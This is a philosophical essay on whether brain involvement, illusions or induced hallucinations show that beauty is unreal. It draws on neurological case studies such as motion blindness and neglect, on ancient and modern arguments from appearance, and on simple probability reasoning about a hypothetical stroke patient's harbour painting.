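Healthy perception is enough to support premise 1, but brain damage makes the premise especially hard to deny. The best-known case is a woman known as L.M. In 1978, blocked veins damaged both sides of her brain in and around the motion region V5. *Selective disturbance of movement vision after bilateral brain damage* (Zihl, von Cramon and Mai, 1983) reported that she had lost most of her ability to see movement, though she could still perceive it by sound and touch.

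*The contribution of LM to the neuroscience of movement vision* (Zihl and Heywood, 2015), a later review of research on L.M., describes what this was like. She saw colours, faces and stationary objects normally, and she could judge how far away things were. But people and cars were "suddenly here and then there", and tea coming out of a pot looked frozen, like a glacier. In tests, she had trouble seeing anything that moved faster than about 6 degrees per second, and a person walking past ten metres away moves at about 8. When researchers examined her again eight years after the first report, her condition had hardly changed.

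L.M. correctly blamed her brain injury and never concluded that the tea had stopped moving. She planned around movements that she could not see. She learned to pour by watching the level in the cup and stopping about a centimetre below the rim, and she found that she wrote much faster with her eyes closed, because the sight of her hand and pencil no longer disturbed her.

Researchers can also cause brief motion blindness (akinetopsia) by stimulating V5. *Akinetopsia*, a review by Browne, Krabbendam and Blom (2025), found reports of 25 patients with the condition and another 27 people in whom researchers had induced it, mostly with magnetic pulses. The stimulation disrupts people's perception of motion without stopping the motion around them.

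Other people lose awareness of one side of space, usually the left, after damage to the right side of the brain. They may leave the food on the left half of the plate or shave only the right half of the face. In one test, Guariglia, Palermo and colleagues asked patients to describe familiar public squares from memory, from two opposite viewpoints (*Neglecting the Left Side of a City Square*, 2013). Of their 96 patients with right-sided damage, 36 neglected the left side of what they perceived, and another 14 neglected the left side only in what they imagined.

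Guariglia and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which two patients looked at four objects and then tried to recall them. The patients omitted the objects on the left. But when they imagined the scene from the opposite side, which put those same objects on the right, they could describe them.

Unlike L.M., people with this condition often don't realise that anything is missing. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on what people know without being aware of it, some patients insist that space has no left side. Their doctors don't take this as evidence that it has none. So the parity argument doesn't depend on the patient recognising the loss.

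Brain damage can affect more complex abilities too. A Swiss woman known as P.S. injured her head in 1992 and has had severe difficulty recognising people by their faces ever since, even though those faces still differ from one another. *A simple behavioral evaluation test of human face identity recognition* reports that she has no trouble recognising other kinds of object.

Number is perhaps a closer comparison with beauty, because we can't detect it with a single sense. Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy*, reviewed 27 cases in which researchers had tested people's ability with numbers after a stroke in the left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. Damage to a groove called the intraparietal sulcus was linked to difficulty in estimating and comparing quantities. Philosophers disagree about whether numbers exist, but it would be odd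 to treat a patient's inability to tell whether nine is more than five as settling the question.

The parity argument refutes the general claim that qualities perceived by means of the brain are never real. It does not show that beauty is real, because people also use their brains when they seem to see things that aren't there, such as ghosts.

A sceptic might reply that people can measure motion independently but can't measure beauty. That difference may be important, but then the lack of a measurement counts against the objectivity of beauty, not the involvement of the brain.

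The other way to resist is to reject premise 2 and accept that motion and shape are not objective either. Nadal, Gallardo and Marty come close to this when they say that form is an attribute of experience. But neuroscientists know about brains by looking at them, or at images of them. If using the brain to perceive shapes showed that objects have no shapes, it would also show that brains have no shapes. There would then be no region at the back of the head for a stroke to damage, and the sceptic would lose the evidence that the argument started from.

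### Two meanings of "beauty depends on the brain"

The argument from implementation can still seem persuasive, probably because "beauty depends on the brain" has two meanings. It can mean that *perceiving* beauty depends on the brain, which hardly anyone denies. It can also mean that beauty *itself* depends on the brain, which is what the sceptic wants to prove. The argument moves from one to the other:

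1. Without a working brain, nobody could perceive beauty.
2. So beauty depends on the brain.
3. So beauty is not in the painting.

If step 2 only restates step 1, step 3 does not follow. If step 2 means that there would be no beauty without brains, it does not follow from step 1. Without a working brain nobody could perceive the Moon's motion either, but the Moon orbited the Earth long before brains existed. Phrases such as "where the brain processes beauty" make it easy to miss the shift between the two meanings of step 2, because they could describe either the perceiving or the thing perceived.

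In some cases, if perceiving something depends on the brain, the thing perceived does too. A headache exists only when someone feels it, so if feeling a headache depends on the brain, the headache does too. The argument would succeed if beauty, like a headache, were nothing beyond the experience of it. But that is what people disagree about, and step 1 gives no reason to believe it.

Response-dependent qualities fall between motion and headaches. The disgustingness of carrion depends on what human brains and noses are generally like, but not on any particular person's brain. A man with a heavy cold may not smell a dead fox, but the fox is no less disgusting.

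David Stove, an Australian philosopher, thought mistakes of this general kind were very common. In 1985 he held a competition to find the worst argument in the world, with half the marks for how bad the argument was and half for how widely philosophers had endorsed it. James Franklin, in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World* (2002), reports that Stove gave the prize to himself. He won with the argument that we can know things only as they are related to us, or only through our own forms of perception, so we cannot know them as they are in themselves. Franklin compares this to saying "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see".

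Philosophers who endorse arguments like Stove's would probably call this unfair. They might think that our ways of perceiving add something to what we perceive, as tinted glasses do. That may be true in some cases, but it is a further claim. Just as wearing glasses is not evidence that they are tinted, perceiving by means of the brain is not evidence that the brain adds something to what we perceive.

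### Does brain activity make projection more likely?

Someone might accept that the brain's role in perceiving beauty does not prove that beauty is unreal, but still think it makes this more likely. Probability theory can help test this by comparing two explanations of the woman's experience before her stroke. Either she *perceived* the painting's beauty, or the painting had none and she *projected* it, treating her own response as if it were a quality of the painting.

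The *likelihood ratio* measures how much a piece of evidence favours one explanation over the other. It is the probability of the evidence if she perceived beauty, divided by its probability if she projected it. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Suppose the brother initially thinks there is a 40% chance that she perceived beauty and a 60% chance that she projected it, so the odds of perception are 2 to 3. He then learns that her brain was active when she admired the painting. This was almost certain, say 99% likely, if she perceived beauty, and equally likely if she projected it, because projecting also takes a brain. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1, so the odds are still 2 to 3 and the chance of perception is still 40%. More scans of the same kind would not change his estimate, whatever it was at the start.

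Other findings could change the odds. The probabilities below are invented, and each row starts again from 40%:

| Finding | Probability if perceived | Probability if projected | Likelihood ratio | New chance of perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her brain is active | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 40% |
| The activity is in a reward region | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 39% |
| Ratings follow the label, whatever the picture | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 18% |
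| People from unrelated traditions choose the same paintings | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 57% |

The second row is for readers who think the *location* of the activity matters. Activity in a reward region might be slightly more likely if beauty is projected, since projection is supposed to start from our own pleasure. But people who perceived real beauty would presumably enjoy it too, so the difference should be small.

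The third row describes an imagined experiment in which researchers swap the labels "masterpiece" and "student copy", and people's ratings follow the labels regardless of which painting is above them. This would be fairly strong evidence of projection, because the paintings would make no difference to the ratings. The fourth row, agreement between strangers, is harder to assess. We would expect strangers to agree if they were all perceiving the same quality, but people with similar brains might also project in similar ways. A sceptic could reasonably put the probability of agreement at 0.6 in both cases, and then the agreement would not change the odds either.

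The last two findings are more informative than a scan because they concern the connection between people's responses and the paintings. A scan could also be informative in this way if, for example, it showed that the activity associated with beauty was the same whichever painting was on the screen.

### The genetic fallacy and its limits

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of treating the origin of a belief as if it settled whether the belief is true. Suppose a man believes that it is raining in Bergen because he tossed a coin and it came up heads. The coin toss is a terrible reason for his belief, but the belief may well be true.

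The coin does matter to whether the man's belief is *justified*, and to whether anyone else should rely on it. Suppose his wife was planning to pack an umbrella because he seemed so sure. Once she learns about the coin, she should ignore his opinion and go back to whatever she thought before, because the coin was just as likely to come up heads in sunshine as in rain (a likelihood ratio of 1). Debunking arguments likewise try to show that a belief's causes have no suitable connection with its truth.

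The fact that the brain carries out perception doesn't show this about beauty. A woman in Bergen who looks out of the window and sees rain also uses her brain to form the belief that it is raining. Her belief is better than the man's because the rain helped to cause it. To debunk judgements of beauty, a sceptic would need to show that they are more like the man's belief than the woman's.

James held that we cannot directly infer a state of mind's value from its origin, or its origin from its value. This needs qualifying for perception, where the two are more closely connected. To say that a sailor sees a ship is partly to say that a ship is causing her experience. If a smear on the window is causing it, she does not see a ship, even if there happens to be one in the same direction. So the origin of an experience can show that it isn't a perception. But the part of the origin that matters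 here is the ship or the smear outside her head, since her brain is involved either way.

James was right that the point also applies in the other direction. Saint Teresa of Ávila might have had "the nervous system of the placidest cow", he said, and this would not save her theology if it failed other tests. Likewise, people who believe in objective beauty can't defend a judgement just by showing that a healthy brain produced it.

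### What neural implementation does refute

James thought that medical materialists had a point against opponents who defended their beliefs by claiming a supernatural origin for them. Likewise, the evidence from neuroscience counts heavily against any claim that we grasp beauty with a soul or a pure intellect that works independently of the body.

If such a faculty existed, damage to the eyes or ears could prevent a painting or a song from reaching it, but the state of the brain should not affect the response to a work that did reach it. Yet a stroke took away the radio announcer's feeling for music that he could still perceive normally, and levodopa and risperidone changed how much people enjoyed the same pieces. These results are much more likely if the brain carries out the response than if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio here is far from 1.

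A defender of the faculty could reply that the soul uses the brain as a pianist uses a piano, and that even a good pianist can't play a broken one. But the original claim was that the faculty works independently of the body, and this reply gives that up. A better reply is that feelings are bodily but the *judgement* that something is beautiful is not. The experiments with levodopa and risperidone measured pleasure, so they do not rule this out. But brain damage can affect even the judgement that one number is larger than another, so it would be strange if judgements of beauty were the exception.

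People can drop the idea that a bodiless faculty perceives beauty and still believe that beauty is mind-independent. A mathematician may need a working parietal lobe to see that nine is more than five, but nine was more than five before parietal lobes existed.

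## Do illusions and distorted perceptions show that the quality perceived is unreal?

The argument from distortion is much older than brain research. Ancient Greek philosophers knew that food can taste different to a sick person, and they disagreed about whether this meant food has no taste of its own. The woman who stopped finding her harbour painting beautiful after a stroke raises the same problem.

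### Conflicting appearances

Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. Harold Fowler, 1921) contains an early version of the argument. Socrates takes Protagoras's claim that "man is the measure of all things" to mean that things are, for each person, the way they appear to that person. When the same wind makes one person feel cold and not another, Protagoras would say that the wind is cold for the first and not for the second, and that neither is mistaken.

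Later in the dialogue, Socrates defends this view on Protagoras's behalf with the example of a sick man whose food tastes bitter. A doctor should try to cure him, because health is a better condition. But the healthy man's perceptions are better than the sick man's without being truer; they are "in no wise truer". By the same reasoning, a treatment that restored the woman's pleasure in her painting would improve her life without correcting any mistake.

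Protagoras's view gives little support to someone who thinks beauty is unreal, because it implies that the painting really was beautiful for the woman before the stroke. He also can't say that the stroke distorted her perception, since he thinks nobody's perception is ever false.

Other philosophers started from similar conflicts and reached different conclusions. According to Lee's *Democritus on appearances and perception*, Democritus, who believed that the world consists of atoms moving in empty space, used such conflicts to argue that nothing is sweet unless it seems sweet to someone. Pasnau, in *Democritus and Secondary Qualities*, reads him as holding that all the qualities we perceive with our senses are conventional. Sextus Empiricus, a doctor and sceptic of the second or third century AD, noted that honey tastes bitter to people with jaundice. He accepted that honey *appears* sweet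 to most of us but suspended judgement about whether it *is* sweet. He also noted that people in love often find their partners beautiful when nobody else does.

The Irish philosopher George Berkeley used the argument to show that the qualities we perceive exist only in minds. In his *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), Philonous asks what happens if you warm one hand, chill the other and put both into the same bowl of water. The water seems cold to one hand and warm to the other. It can't be both at once, so Philonous concludes that the heat we feel is not in the water.

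| Philosopher | What follows if honey tastes sweet to one person and bitter to another |
|---|---|
| Protagoras | It is sweet for one and bitter for the other |
| Democritus | It is neither sweet nor bitter in itself |
| Sextus | We should suspend judgement about what it is like |
| Berkeley | Sweetness and bitterness exist only in minds |

These conclusions can't all be right, so the conflict alone doesn't establish any of them, and each philosopher needs a further premise. Berkeley's conclusion is also less of a threat to beauty than it sounds, because he didn't think qualities in the mind were unreal. His character Philonous complains about philosophers who would "deprive these noble and delightful scenes of all reality".

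In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell drew different conclusions about a table's colour and its shape. The colour seems to vary with the light and the viewer's position, and none of the colours we see has a better claim than the others to be the real one. "To avoid favouritism", Russell denied that the table has any one colour in itself. The apparent shape varies too, since a rectangular table doesn't look rectangular from most positions, but Russell concluded only that we infer the real shape from what we see. A sceptic about beauty would need to explain why we should treat beauty as Russell treated colour rather than as he treated shape.

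### The missing premise

Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, looked for the assumption behind these arguments in *Conflicting Appearances*, a 1979 lecture published by the British Academy (1981). He suggested that they rely on the idea that if a thing really has a quality, it must appear to have it to everyone. Applied to the painting, the argument would be:

1. The painting appears beautiful to some people and not to others.
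2. If the painting were really beautiful, it would appear beautiful to everyone.
3. So the painting is not really beautiful.

The conclusion follows, but premise 2 is very hard to believe once stated. A round coin looks round only from directly in front, so by the same reasoning no coin is round. Burnyeat thought the premise was tempting because people think of perception as looking through a clear window. If it were, we would see things just as they are, and any variation in how they looked would be a sign that something was wrong with what we saw.

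A better version of the argument replaces premise 2 with the claim that neither appearance is truer than the other. In *Democritus on knowledge and the senses*, Lee finds a step of this kind in ancient reports of Democritus. The revised argument is also close to the careful version of the argument from distortion.

This version proves less. If two witnesses disagree about the colour of a getaway car and neither is more reliable, the police don't know what colour the car was, but they don't conclude that it had no colour. Berkeley himself admitted in an earlier book, *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), that such arguments do not so much prove that an object has no colour as that we can't tell by our senses which colour is the true one. To conclude that the painting has no real beauty, a sceptic would have to add that nothing could count as its true beauty, which is what the argument was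 supposed to show.

### Aristotle's answer

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle denied that all appearances have equal authority. He was surprised that anyone would ask whether colours are as they appear to the healthy or to the sick, or whether things are as heavy as they seem to the weak or to the strong. He thought that the people who raised these questions did not take them seriously, since nobody in Libya who dreams that he is in Athens gets up and sets off for the concert hall.

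Aristotle also pointed out that a doctor's opinion about whether a patient will recover has more authority than an ignorant person's, and that sight has more authority than taste about colour. He accepted that the same wine might seem sweet at one time and not at another, because the wine or the drinker's body had changed. But he thought that what it is to be sweet stays the same.

Aristotle's opponents could say that "healthy" just means "like most people". He reports their argument that if all but two or three people were ill, the rest would think those few were the sick ones. Sextus later added that healthy people are also in a condition, which is natural for them just as sickness is natural for the sick. Anyone who tries to judge between them must be in some condition too, and so is a party to the dispute. Aristotle had already dismissed the question of who is to judge who is healthy,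 comparing it to wondering whether we are now asleep or awake.

This dismissal is too quick, but in many cases we can answer Sextus better by finding a check that does not depend on the disputed perceptions. We can find out whether the doctor was right by waiting to see whether the patient recovers. We can also put a thermometer in Berkeley's bowl. A reading of 25°C explains why the water feels cool to a hot hand and warm to a cold one, so the conflicting sensations become evidence about the hands.

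No instrument measures beauty the way a thermometer measures temperature. Aristotle shows that some perceivers can be more reliable than others, so disagreement alone does not make them all equally reliable. But he does not show that the woman was a better judge of her painting before the stroke. Anyone who believes she was needs a way to identify good judges of beauty other than choosing the people who like the painting.

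### The argument from illusion

Twentieth-century philosophers developed a more precise argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail. The white wall that looks yellow in unusual lighting can again serve as an example.

1. It seems to the viewer that something is yellow, although the wall is not yellow.
2. Whenever it seems to someone that something has a quality of this kind, they are directly aware of something that does have it.
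3. So the viewer is directly aware of something yellow, and not of the wall.
4. The same account must apply to accurate perception as to illusions.
5. So even when the wall looks white, the viewer is not directly aware of it.

We are *directly* aware of something when we are aware of it without having to be aware of something else first. Philosophers who accept the argument usually conclude that we are directly aware of *sense-data*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sense-datum has the qualities it appears to have. Philosophers usually distinguish it from the physical object. In this case, the sense-datum would be something yellow that the viewer experiences while facing the white wall.

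Premise 2, which the philosopher Howard Robinson calls the Phenomenal Principle, is the most controversial. C. D. Broad defended it by asking why a penny seen at an angle looks elliptical and not some other shape. He thought this would be hard to explain if nothing elliptical were before the mind. But geometry explains much of it. If you tilt a round penny 60 degrees away from facing you, its outline takes up half as much of your view in one direction as in the other, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. Broad could reply that this explains the pattern of light reaching the eye and not the experience itself. But just as a story about a giant doesn't have to be written on large paper, an explanation of the experience doesn't have to include an elliptical object.

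Step 3 doesn't follow from the first two steps either. Even if the viewer is aware of something yellow that isn't the wall, they might also be directly aware of the wall. The encyclopedia reports French and Walters's criticism that the argument needs another premise to rule this out.

Philosophers often support premise 4 by saying that accurate perception and illusion shade into each other. As you turn the tilted penny to face you, the ellipse gradually becomes a circle, and you never seem to stop seeing one kind of thing and start seeing another. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin criticised the related assumption that we would notice if we were aware of very different things in the two cases. Lawlor (2017) recounts in *Austin on Perception, Knowledge and Meaning* that Austin asked whether someone who knows that lemons and soap are different kinds of thing should expect that no soap could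 look just like a lemon.

Even if all its premises were true, the argument from illusion would not show that beauty is unreal. Like the argument from hallucination, its conclusion is only about what we are directly aware of. The wall can still be white even if we are not directly aware of its color.

Premise 2 is also a problem for the sceptic. If it applies to beauty, then whenever something seems beautiful to the woman, she is aware of something that *is* beautiful. That thing would probably be a sense-datum rather than the canvas, but the argument would still imply that beauty exists. A sceptic who says that the painting only *seemed* beautiful, and that nothing was beautiful, has to reject premise 2.

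### A straight stick in water

Ayer, Austin's main target, used the example of a straight stick that looks bent when half of it is in water. In lectures published as *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962), Austin asked why anyone should expect a straight thing always to look straight. He compared the stick to a church disguised as a barn. We see a church that looks like a barn, and we don't need to suppose we see some third thing.

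The stick's bent look is a fact about how straight sticks look in water. It is public, because everyone standing in the same place can see it and a camera records it too. It is also predictable, because light changes direction as it leaves the water. To someone looking almost straight down, things in water appear at about three-quarters of their real depth. If the stick goes in at 45 degrees and its tip is 40 centimetres down, the tip appears to be about 30 centimetres down and the submerged part seems to slope at about 37 degrees, so a stick that looked straight in these conditions would have to be bent.

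A person who knows this can look at the stick, see that it looks bent and learn that it is straight. By contrast, a man would be misperceiving the stick if a brain injury made straight sticks look bent to him even on dry land. Other people wouldn't see the bend, a camera wouldn't record it, and we would have to examine him to explain it. If he saw a bent stick where there was no stick, he would be hallucinating, which raises the separate question of whether his experience has anything in common with ordinary sight.

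Philosophers usually call the stick in water an illusion, and it is one in the sense that the stick looks bent but isn't. Austin thought the case was too familiar to be called one. He also accused Ayer of confusing illusions with *delusions*, in which a person believes in something that isn't there, such as a plot against them. If we group the stick with delusions, we can easily conclude that what we see must be something unreal.

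But an appearance can be public and predictable without being accurate. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines seem to have different lengths because the arrowheads on one point outwards and those on the other point inwards. Most people see this difference even in a photograph, though a ruler shows that the photographed lines are equal. Unlike the bend in the stick, which is already in the light that reaches the camera, the difference between the lines arises in the people who look at them.

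A sceptic could say that beauty is like the Müller-Lyer illusion, a mistake that many people make in the same way. Photographs of a beautiful face usually look beautiful, but this doesn't settle whether the beauty is in the photograph or only in our response to it. However, we know that the two lines in the illusion are equal because we can measure them, and the sceptic has no comparable measurement to show that a painting that looks beautiful isn't beautiful.

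### One painting in four conditions

The difference between appearance and misperception helps sort out the many ways the same painting can look different. Suppose four people look at the harbour painting: one by candlelight, one with a cataract, one during a migraine and one after a stroke.

Candlelight contains relatively little blue light, so the painted sea looks dull and the sails look yellowish. Everyone in the room sees this, and a camera set for daylight records it. The viewer is seeing how the painting looks by candlelight, which may be beautiful in its own way. They are mistaken about the painting only if they think the sea will look just as dull in the morning.

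A cataract clouds the lens of the eye and can turn it yellow, so the sea may again look dull and the masts blurred. This time the change affects only one person, so we naturally call it a misperception, though someone with healthy eyes could get a similar view through yellowed, cloudy plastic. Old varnish can have a similar effect, but in that case the surface of the painting has changed. The yellowing can be on the painting, in the room or in the eye, and whether we call the result a misperception depends partly on whether we count the lens as part of the viewer or part of the viewing conditions.

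In some migraines, a shimmering zigzag pattern drifts across a person's vision for perhaps twenty minutes. If this happens while they are looking at a painting of a sunlit harbour, they can usually tell that the pattern isn't on the canvas, because it moves when their eyes move. The zigzag is closer to a hallucination than an illusion, since there is no zigzag object. If it hides two of the painted boats, the person also misperceives the painting. And if bright light hurts, they may dislike the painting even when they can see all of it.

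In each of these cases we can find out what has gone wrong. We can open the curtains, replace the lens or wait for the migraine to pass, and then explain why the painting looked different. None of these cases gives us reason to think that the sea has no colour or that the boats don't exist.

The woman's stroke is different because the usual tests don't find any mistake. She can name the colours and count the boats. If beauty is a real quality of the painting, she may be failing to perceive it. If beauty is only a response that people have to paintings, she has stopped having that response. Both descriptions fit everything we know about her. The comparison with the cataract shows that her loss is *compatible* with the painting still being beautiful, but saying that her loss is just like a cataract assumes that there was beauty for her to miss.

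### Beauty in the appearance

Another possibility is that beauty belongs to how things look and sound. Mountains on the horizon may look soft and blue even though they are made of grey rock. A walker who admires the blue is not mistaken about the rock. The walker finds the mountains' appearance from that distance beautiful, and they really do look that way from there.

A rainbow is a useful comparison because it would be odd to call it an illusion, even though it is not a coloured arch that someone could touch. Two people standing apart see light from different raindrops, and the rainbow moves if they walk towards it. But people can photograph it, and they can predict that its main arc will appear at about 42 degrees from the point directly opposite the Sun. They can also be wrong about it, for instance by saying that red is on the inside of the main arc or by mistaking a sticker on the window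 for a rainbow.

As Lawlor explains, Austin thought that we can't say whether something is real until we know "A real what?" A decoy is not a real duck, but it is still a material object. A rainbow is not a real arch, but it is a real rainbow. If someone says that the painting's beauty is not real, we can ask what they think it fails to be. It may not be a physical property like weight, but it could still be a real feature of how the painting looks.

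An object can easily look straight without being straight. With paintings, the gap between looking beautiful and being beautiful is much narrower. If a painting looked beautiful to all suitable viewers in good light, it would be strange to add that it might still be ugly. So a theory that places beauty in appearances doesn't make every experience of beauty an illusion, because a thing only has to look a certain way to be beautiful.

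The gap does not disappear completely, because not every viewer is suitable. If any appearance would do, the painting would be beautiful to the woman before her stroke and not afterwards, as Protagoras would say, and nobody could be wrong. Things that don't have a look or a sound are also a problem. People call mathematical proofs beautiful, and it is not obvious what the appearance of a proof would be, since changing the font makes no difference to it.

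### Does error presuppose truth?

Some philosophers think they can rule out the possibility that we are always mistaken about beauty. Gilbert Ryle argued in *Dilemmas* (1954) that there can be counterfeit coins only where there are genuine coins to imitate. Similarly, he thought, the possibility of mistakes in perception can't show that all perception might be mistaken, because the idea of a mistake depends on the idea of getting things right.

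This is a good reply to someone who says both that the stroke distorted the woman's perception of beauty and that there was nothing to perceive correctly. But it doesn't show that anything is beautiful, because people can be wrong about a quality that nothing has. For centuries people reported that their neighbours were witches with magical powers. All of these reports were false, though no real witches existed. The accusers only needed some idea of what a witch would be.

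So a false judgement requires an idea of what would make it true, but not a true example. A sceptic can say that judgements of beauty are like accusations of witchcraft, in that we understand them and they are all false. But if nothing is beautiful, it follows, strangely, that the woman's perception of the painting was mistaken for twenty years and the stroke corrected it.

The sceptic can accept this but still needs a reason to believe that nothing is beautiful. We reject witchcraft because we know a lot about why cows die and crops fail, and curses have nothing to do with it, not because witnesses disagreed or some of them were ill. A comparable case against beauty would have to explain people's judgements of beauty without assuming that anything is beautiful, and illusions and injuries don't provide that explanation by themselves.

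Philosophers of the Nyaya school in classical India had a more detailed account of how error depends on truth. In one of their standard examples, a person sees a piece of shell on the beach and takes it for silver. The shell is real, and so is silver, which the person has seen elsewhere. The mistake is attributing to the shell a quality that belongs to something else. On this view, error depends on earlier correct perception, so a person who had never encountered silver could not mistake a shell for it.

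The Nyaya view can explain belief in witches, because people could combine women, malice and supposed causes of misfortune, all of which they had encountered separately. Beauty is harder to break into parts. If it is a simple quality, and we can't misperceive a simple quality we have never encountered, then we must have encountered beauty somewhere. But a sceptic could say that we encountered it in our own pleasure, which we then project onto the painting. The error would still draw on something real, so the Nyaya view is compatible with beauty existing only in our feelings.

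### A damaged detector

A damaged metal detector illustrates what an injury can and can't tell us. Suppose someone tests a detector at 100 spots on a beach, half of which have a coin under them. It beeps at 90% of the spots with a coin (hits) and 10% of the spots without one (false alarms). After someone drops it, it beeps at 50% of each.

| Detector | Hits | False alarms | Chance of a coin after a beep | Chance of a coin after silence |
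|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 90% | 10% |
| Damaged | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 50% |

After the fall, the owner can't learn from a beep whether a coin is there. Half the spots have coins, and the chance of a coin is still half whether or not the detector beeps. The coins are still where they were, so the damage is a reason to stop trusting the detector, but not to doubt that there are coins. If the woman's ability to perceive beauty has failed in a similar way, her finding the painting flat is no evidence that it isn't beautiful.

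However, the example assumes that there are coins. The hit rate is the share of coins that the detector finds, so someone had to dig to work it out. We have no comparable way to check whether a viewer is right about a painting's beauty. Without digging, the owner could not even tell from the number of beeps that the detector had broken, since it beeps at 50 of the 100 spots whether it is working or broken.

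The owner could test the detectors by sweeping the beach twice with each. If a detector's errors are independent each time, the working detector will give the same result on both sweeps at about 82% of the spots (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), and the damaged one at only 50%. So the owner can show that a detector is responding to something in the sand without knowing what is there. But a detector that reliably beeped at bottle tops would pass this test on a beach with no coins. Likewise, if people keep finding the same paintings beautiful, they are probably responding to something about those paintings, but it would take another argument to show that it is beauty.

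## If the brain alone can produce an experience, is the quality only in the brain?

Surgeons looking for the source of a patient's epileptic seizures sometimes place electrodes in or on the brain. A small current through one of these can make the patient see or feel something that matches nothing in the room, much as crossing the right wires in a metal detector will make it beep over empty sand. The premise of the argument from production is that a brain state could likewise produce an experience of beauty with nothing beautiful present. Its conclusion is that beauty is only in the brain.

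### Faces, rainbows and bliss

*Facephenes and rainbows* (Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient with electrodes along his fusiform gyri, two folds on the underside of the brain. One area responded strongly to faces, and a nearby site responded most to colour. When the researchers stimulated the face area, the man saw a face on top of whatever object he was looking at. When they stimulated colour sites, he saw rainbows on top of the object. The objects otherwise looked the same to him as before.

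The faces were faint and brief. According to Discover's *Facephenes*, the man looked at a plain box and saw two eyes and a mouth for about a second. When he looked at a ball, he saw a sideways face that reminded him of a cartoon character. These cases might count as illusions, since he was looking at real objects. But another patient, described in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, reported seeing a face during stimulation while his eyes were closed, which is a hallucination.

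Surgeons can't produce such experiences at will. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation research, notes that current in the higher visual areas often has no noticeable effect, and that some studies report faces or whole scenes while others report only simple shapes and spots of colour. Li, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Substrates of External and Internal Visual Sensations*, collected reports from 40 patients and found that some sensations seemed to be out in the world while others were more like mental images. Researchers also have to rely on what patients tell them, and Sjöberg (2022), in *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, warns that the conversation between patient and surgeon can affect how patients interpret their experiences, although his subject is memories, not faces.

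The argument from production needs a case in which stimulating the brain makes someone experience beauty, not just see a face. The closest may be a 23-year-old woman whom the neurologist Fabienne Picard and her colleagues studied. According to *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures*, since the age of 12 she had had seizures that brought intense bliss, a feeling of floating and unusually vivid colours. When the doctors stimulated the upper front part of her right insula, she felt "a very pleasant funny sensation of floating and a sweet shiver" in her arms, as she did in her seizures. None of the other electrodes produced a similar sensation, and stimulating her right amygdala made her anxious.

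The current might have set off one of her seizures. But *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences* includes a recording from another patient, in whom five seconds of current in the insula brought on an ecstatic feeling with no visible abnormal discharge afterwards. This patient was one of three in whom Bartolomei, Picard and colleagues produced such feelings. Ecstatic seizures are rare, so there are few people to study. *Ecstatic and gelastic seizures related to the hypothalamus* mentions a review that found only 52 published patients.

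The woman's experience had something in common with an experience of beauty. People often shiver with pleasure at music, and the right anterior insula also stood out in Brown's analysis of brain scans. But she described a feeling in her own body. She did not say that anything in the room looked beautiful, and someone can feel blissful without finding anything around them beautiful. According to *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy*, researchers first suspected the insula because patients with ecstatic seizures described physical well-being and greater awareness of themselves.

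Stimulating the brain with electrodes has made people see faces and colours and feel bliss, but making an ordinary object look beautiful would be much better evidence for the argument's first premise. That premise is probably true anyway, because people dream of beautiful gardens that have never existed.

### The causal argument from hallucination

The second premise was that whatever is true of the experience in such a case is true of every experience of beauty. Howard Robinson, who named the Phenomenal Principle, supported a similar premise by claiming, roughly, that the same immediate cause produces the same effect. Suppose that before the woman's stroke, a surgeon had recorded the exact state of her brain while she admired her harbour painting, and could later recreate that state while she sat in a dark room.

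1. The woman's brain could be in the same state in the dark room as in front of the painting.
2. If two experiences have the same immediate cause in the brain, they are experiences of the same kind.
3. So her hallucination in the dark room and her perception of the painting are experiences of the same kind.
4. The painting and its beauty are not part of the hallucination, because they are not there.
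5. So they are not part of her perception either.

Step 5 contradicts naïve realism. Philosophers of perception usually use this term more narrowly than Nadal, Gallardo and Marty do. French and Phillips (2023) explain in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science* that naïve realists think the things we see are literally part of our experience of them, just as a wall is part of a car's crashing into it, and that crash could not happen without the wall.

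Like the argument from illusion, this argument is about the woman's experience, not the painting. Surgeons can similarly make a man see a face where there isn't one, but this doesn't show that faces exist only in the brain. To show that the painting is not beautiful, a sceptic would also have to claim that a thing has a quality only if the quality is part of our experience of it, and hardly anyone believes this about faces.

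The argument does threaten one reason for believing in beauty, that we seem to perceive it directly. So it matters whether the first two steps are true.

Step 1 goes far beyond what surgeons can do, since a cartoon face that lasts a second is very different from seeing a whole painting. But the argument requires only that such a hallucination be possible. Some naïve realists deny even this. Peter Epstein, in *In Defense of the Armchair*, finds their denial unpromising, and it is hard to see what would prevent a brain from being in the same state as when someone sees the painting, but with no painting there.

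Step 2 is more doubtful. If sunlight burns one person's arm and an ultraviolet lamp burns another's, both arms may be red and sore in exactly the same way, but only the first person has *sunburn*, because sunburn has to come from the sun. Similarly, seeing a painting might be a kind of state that has to involve a painting. Robinson could reply that he is interested in what the experience is like, which corresponds to the soreness, and the soreness is the same in both arms.

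### Representationalism and disjunctivism

Representationalists accept that the woman's two experiences are of the same kind. They think that an experience represents the world as being a certain way, truly or falsely. Suppose a ferry company sends its passengers the message "The ferry is late" on Monday and Tuesday, but the ferry is late only on Monday. The messages are the same, and Tuesday's mistake is no evidence that ferries are never late. Similarly, both of the woman's experiences represent a beautiful painting in front of her. The one in the dark room is false, but the other may be true.

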